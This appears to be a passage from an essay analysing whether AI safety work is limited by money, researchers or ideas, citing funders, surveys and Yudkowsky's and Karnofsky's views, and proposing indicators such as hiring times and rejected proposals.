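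Advocacy groups have the strongest case for being short of money. The Counterfactual points out that the chipmaker Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, and that a bipartisan bill to limit chip exports then failed. The lobbying may not have been the cause, but safety groups had far less to spend on the other side. The blog also suggests that money could partly solve the shortage of researchers. It says most senior machine learning researchers at the AI companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million, so donors could afford to hire some of them. Hiring a hundred at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026. Yet the same post calls the shortage of grantmakers "a binding constraint on everything else".

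Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) compares AI safety with climate change, on which nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year. This figure shows how much money an older cause can use, though climate groups have had decades to build up their staff.

The promised money may also fail to arrive. Geneva Global warns charities that they could spend more than 18 months courting one AI donor without success. It also points to the many aid groups that suffered when USAID, the US government's aid agency, suddenly collapsed in 2025. A safety group that budgets for donations it never receives will have a funding gap, even if its donors have billions on paper.

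This position is weaker for established research groups. Luke Muehlhauser attributes some of their funding gaps to a queue at Coefficient Giving, which more money would not shorten.

### People

Muehlhauser and MATS hold the opposite view. MATS's interviews pointed to a shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. A donor can double a laboratory's budget quickly, but a new recruit needs years to develop a senior researcher's judgment. In the basic case of the mentor model, the number of mentors takes almost five years to double. Grantmakers to choose the projects are also scarce.

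80,000 Hours argues that higher pay is not a simple fix for a shortage of skilled people, because finding the right person takes time, training takes longer, and people who choose a job for its purpose may respond little to a raise. It still advises organizations that lack a particular skill to consider paying more for it.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is small, and some of them may have lacked what employers need. But if safety groups are turning away good managers because no one in the field can vouch for them, part of the shortage comes from how they hire, which they could fix faster than they could train new ones.

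### Ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, made the case in a 2022 essay that ideas are the limit. He wrote that funders could not get great alignment work by paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each, because the newcomers would not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. On this view, the field has few agreed problems on which ten times the effort would help, so extra researchers tend to work on whatever they can measure.

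The worry that ideas will be the limit is as old as the funding debate. Todd reported in 2015 that some funders doubted whether safety research could make progress at all and were waiting for someone to show that it could. One leader in the 2019 survey said that in open-ended work it was hard to find the right path "regardless of the talent or money available".

Coefficient Giving is now paying Jacob Tsimerman to bring leading mathematicians into the field, which is close to the experiment that Yudkowsky advised against. If they produce an approach that alignment researchers take up, Yudkowsky's argument will look much weaker. Finding out will take years, and researchers may disagree about whether the approach is any good.

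Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the position is out of date. He told 80,000 Hours that people once needed to be theorists or self-starters to contribute, but that "whatever your skills are" there is now probably a way to help. That seems right for testing models, protecting them from theft and drafting rules. But it is still unclear whether anyone knows how to make a system safe if it is much more capable than people, which is the problem Yudkowsky had in mind.

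The two may also model ideas differently. 80,000 Hours treats ideas as productivity, a number that multiplies everything else. On that view, poor ideas make each dollar less useful, but ten times the money and people still gives ten times the output. If ideas are instead a third input, weighted equally with money and people, the same expansion gives 4.6 times the output when σ is 1, 2.5 times when σ is 0.5, and no increase when the three are needed in fixed proportion.

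I suspect ideas are scarce largely because few people can produce them. New research directions come from the researchers MATS calls connectors, and Yudkowsky complains mostly that hardly anyone can do this work or recognize it. Money could still help by giving more people time to try, but most of them would fail.

### AI agents as a way round the shortage

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher. They planned to use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it. If that worked, funders could buy research labor almost at once, and σ would become very high. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, but this is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

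Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers this August is better evidence, although people still chose the problems and checked the tests. If choosing and checking take 30 per cent of a researcher's time and agents do everything else, each researcher can produce at most 3.3 times as much. That limit rises if agents also speed up the choosing and checking, but somebody has to decide when to trust them.

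The employers MATS interviewed said automation was raising the standard they expected of people. Agents would therefore replace junior researchers first, and the field already has far more junior applicants than places. Senior researchers would then have more results to judge.

### What each view predicts

Each view implies different things that outsiders could observe over the next two or three years.

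| Sign | If money is the limit | If people are the limit | If ideas are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fill senior posts | Short once someone funds the salary | Long, even at high pay | Long only for people who set research directions |
| Rejected proposals that would have passed the old bar | Many, for lack of funds | Many, for lack of reviewers | Few |
| Unspent balances | Small | Growing | Growing |
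| Pay | Steady | Rising fastest for senior staff | Rising for a few people with original work behind them |
| New research directions | More and better as funding grows | Good, but slow to start | Mostly variations on existing work |

Data on senior posts are patchy. Coefficient has ended hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it planned, which suggests that people will be the limit, but no one publishes how long safety groups take to fill their jobs. The groups could easily do this by recording when each post opened and closed.

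The only evidence about rejected proposals is recollections and examples. A former Coefficient grantmaker remembers Coefficient turning down plausible proposals for lack of staff, and the Long-Term Future Fund described proposals it turned down in 2023 for lack of money. A funder could settle much of this question by recording whether it rejected each proposal for lack of money, lack of staff time, or insufficient quality.

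American nonprofits report their year-end assets in tax returns, but the 2026 returns are not public yet. A large balance also wouldn't necessarily mean that a group lacked staff or good ideas, because after FTX's collapse a sensible group might keep two years of salaries in the bank anyway. MATS's higher stipend is one of the few signs of rising pay inside the field, but it could reflect competition from the AI companies as much as donors' money.

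There is no data on new research directions, although they matter most for the dispute between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Reviewers could score a sample of research plans from 2023 and 2027 with the dates hidden, then check how many other groups had built on each one. Plans from 2027 would refer to newer models, so hiding the dates would take some editing.

Repeating a survey could give an estimate of σ. Funding is on course to grow by a factor of about 3.3 between 2025 and 2026. If the workforce grows by a fifth, money per person will rise by a factor of about 2.7. Once groups are spending at that rate, the amount leaders would want in exchange for leaving a senior post empty should rise by a factor of about 1.6 if σ is 2, 2.7 if it is 1 and 7 if it is 0.5. But answers to the 2024 survey typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a new survey would have to ask the same people at many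 safety groups the same question before and after the money arrives. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell their shares until spring 2027, which leaves a few months to collect the first answers.
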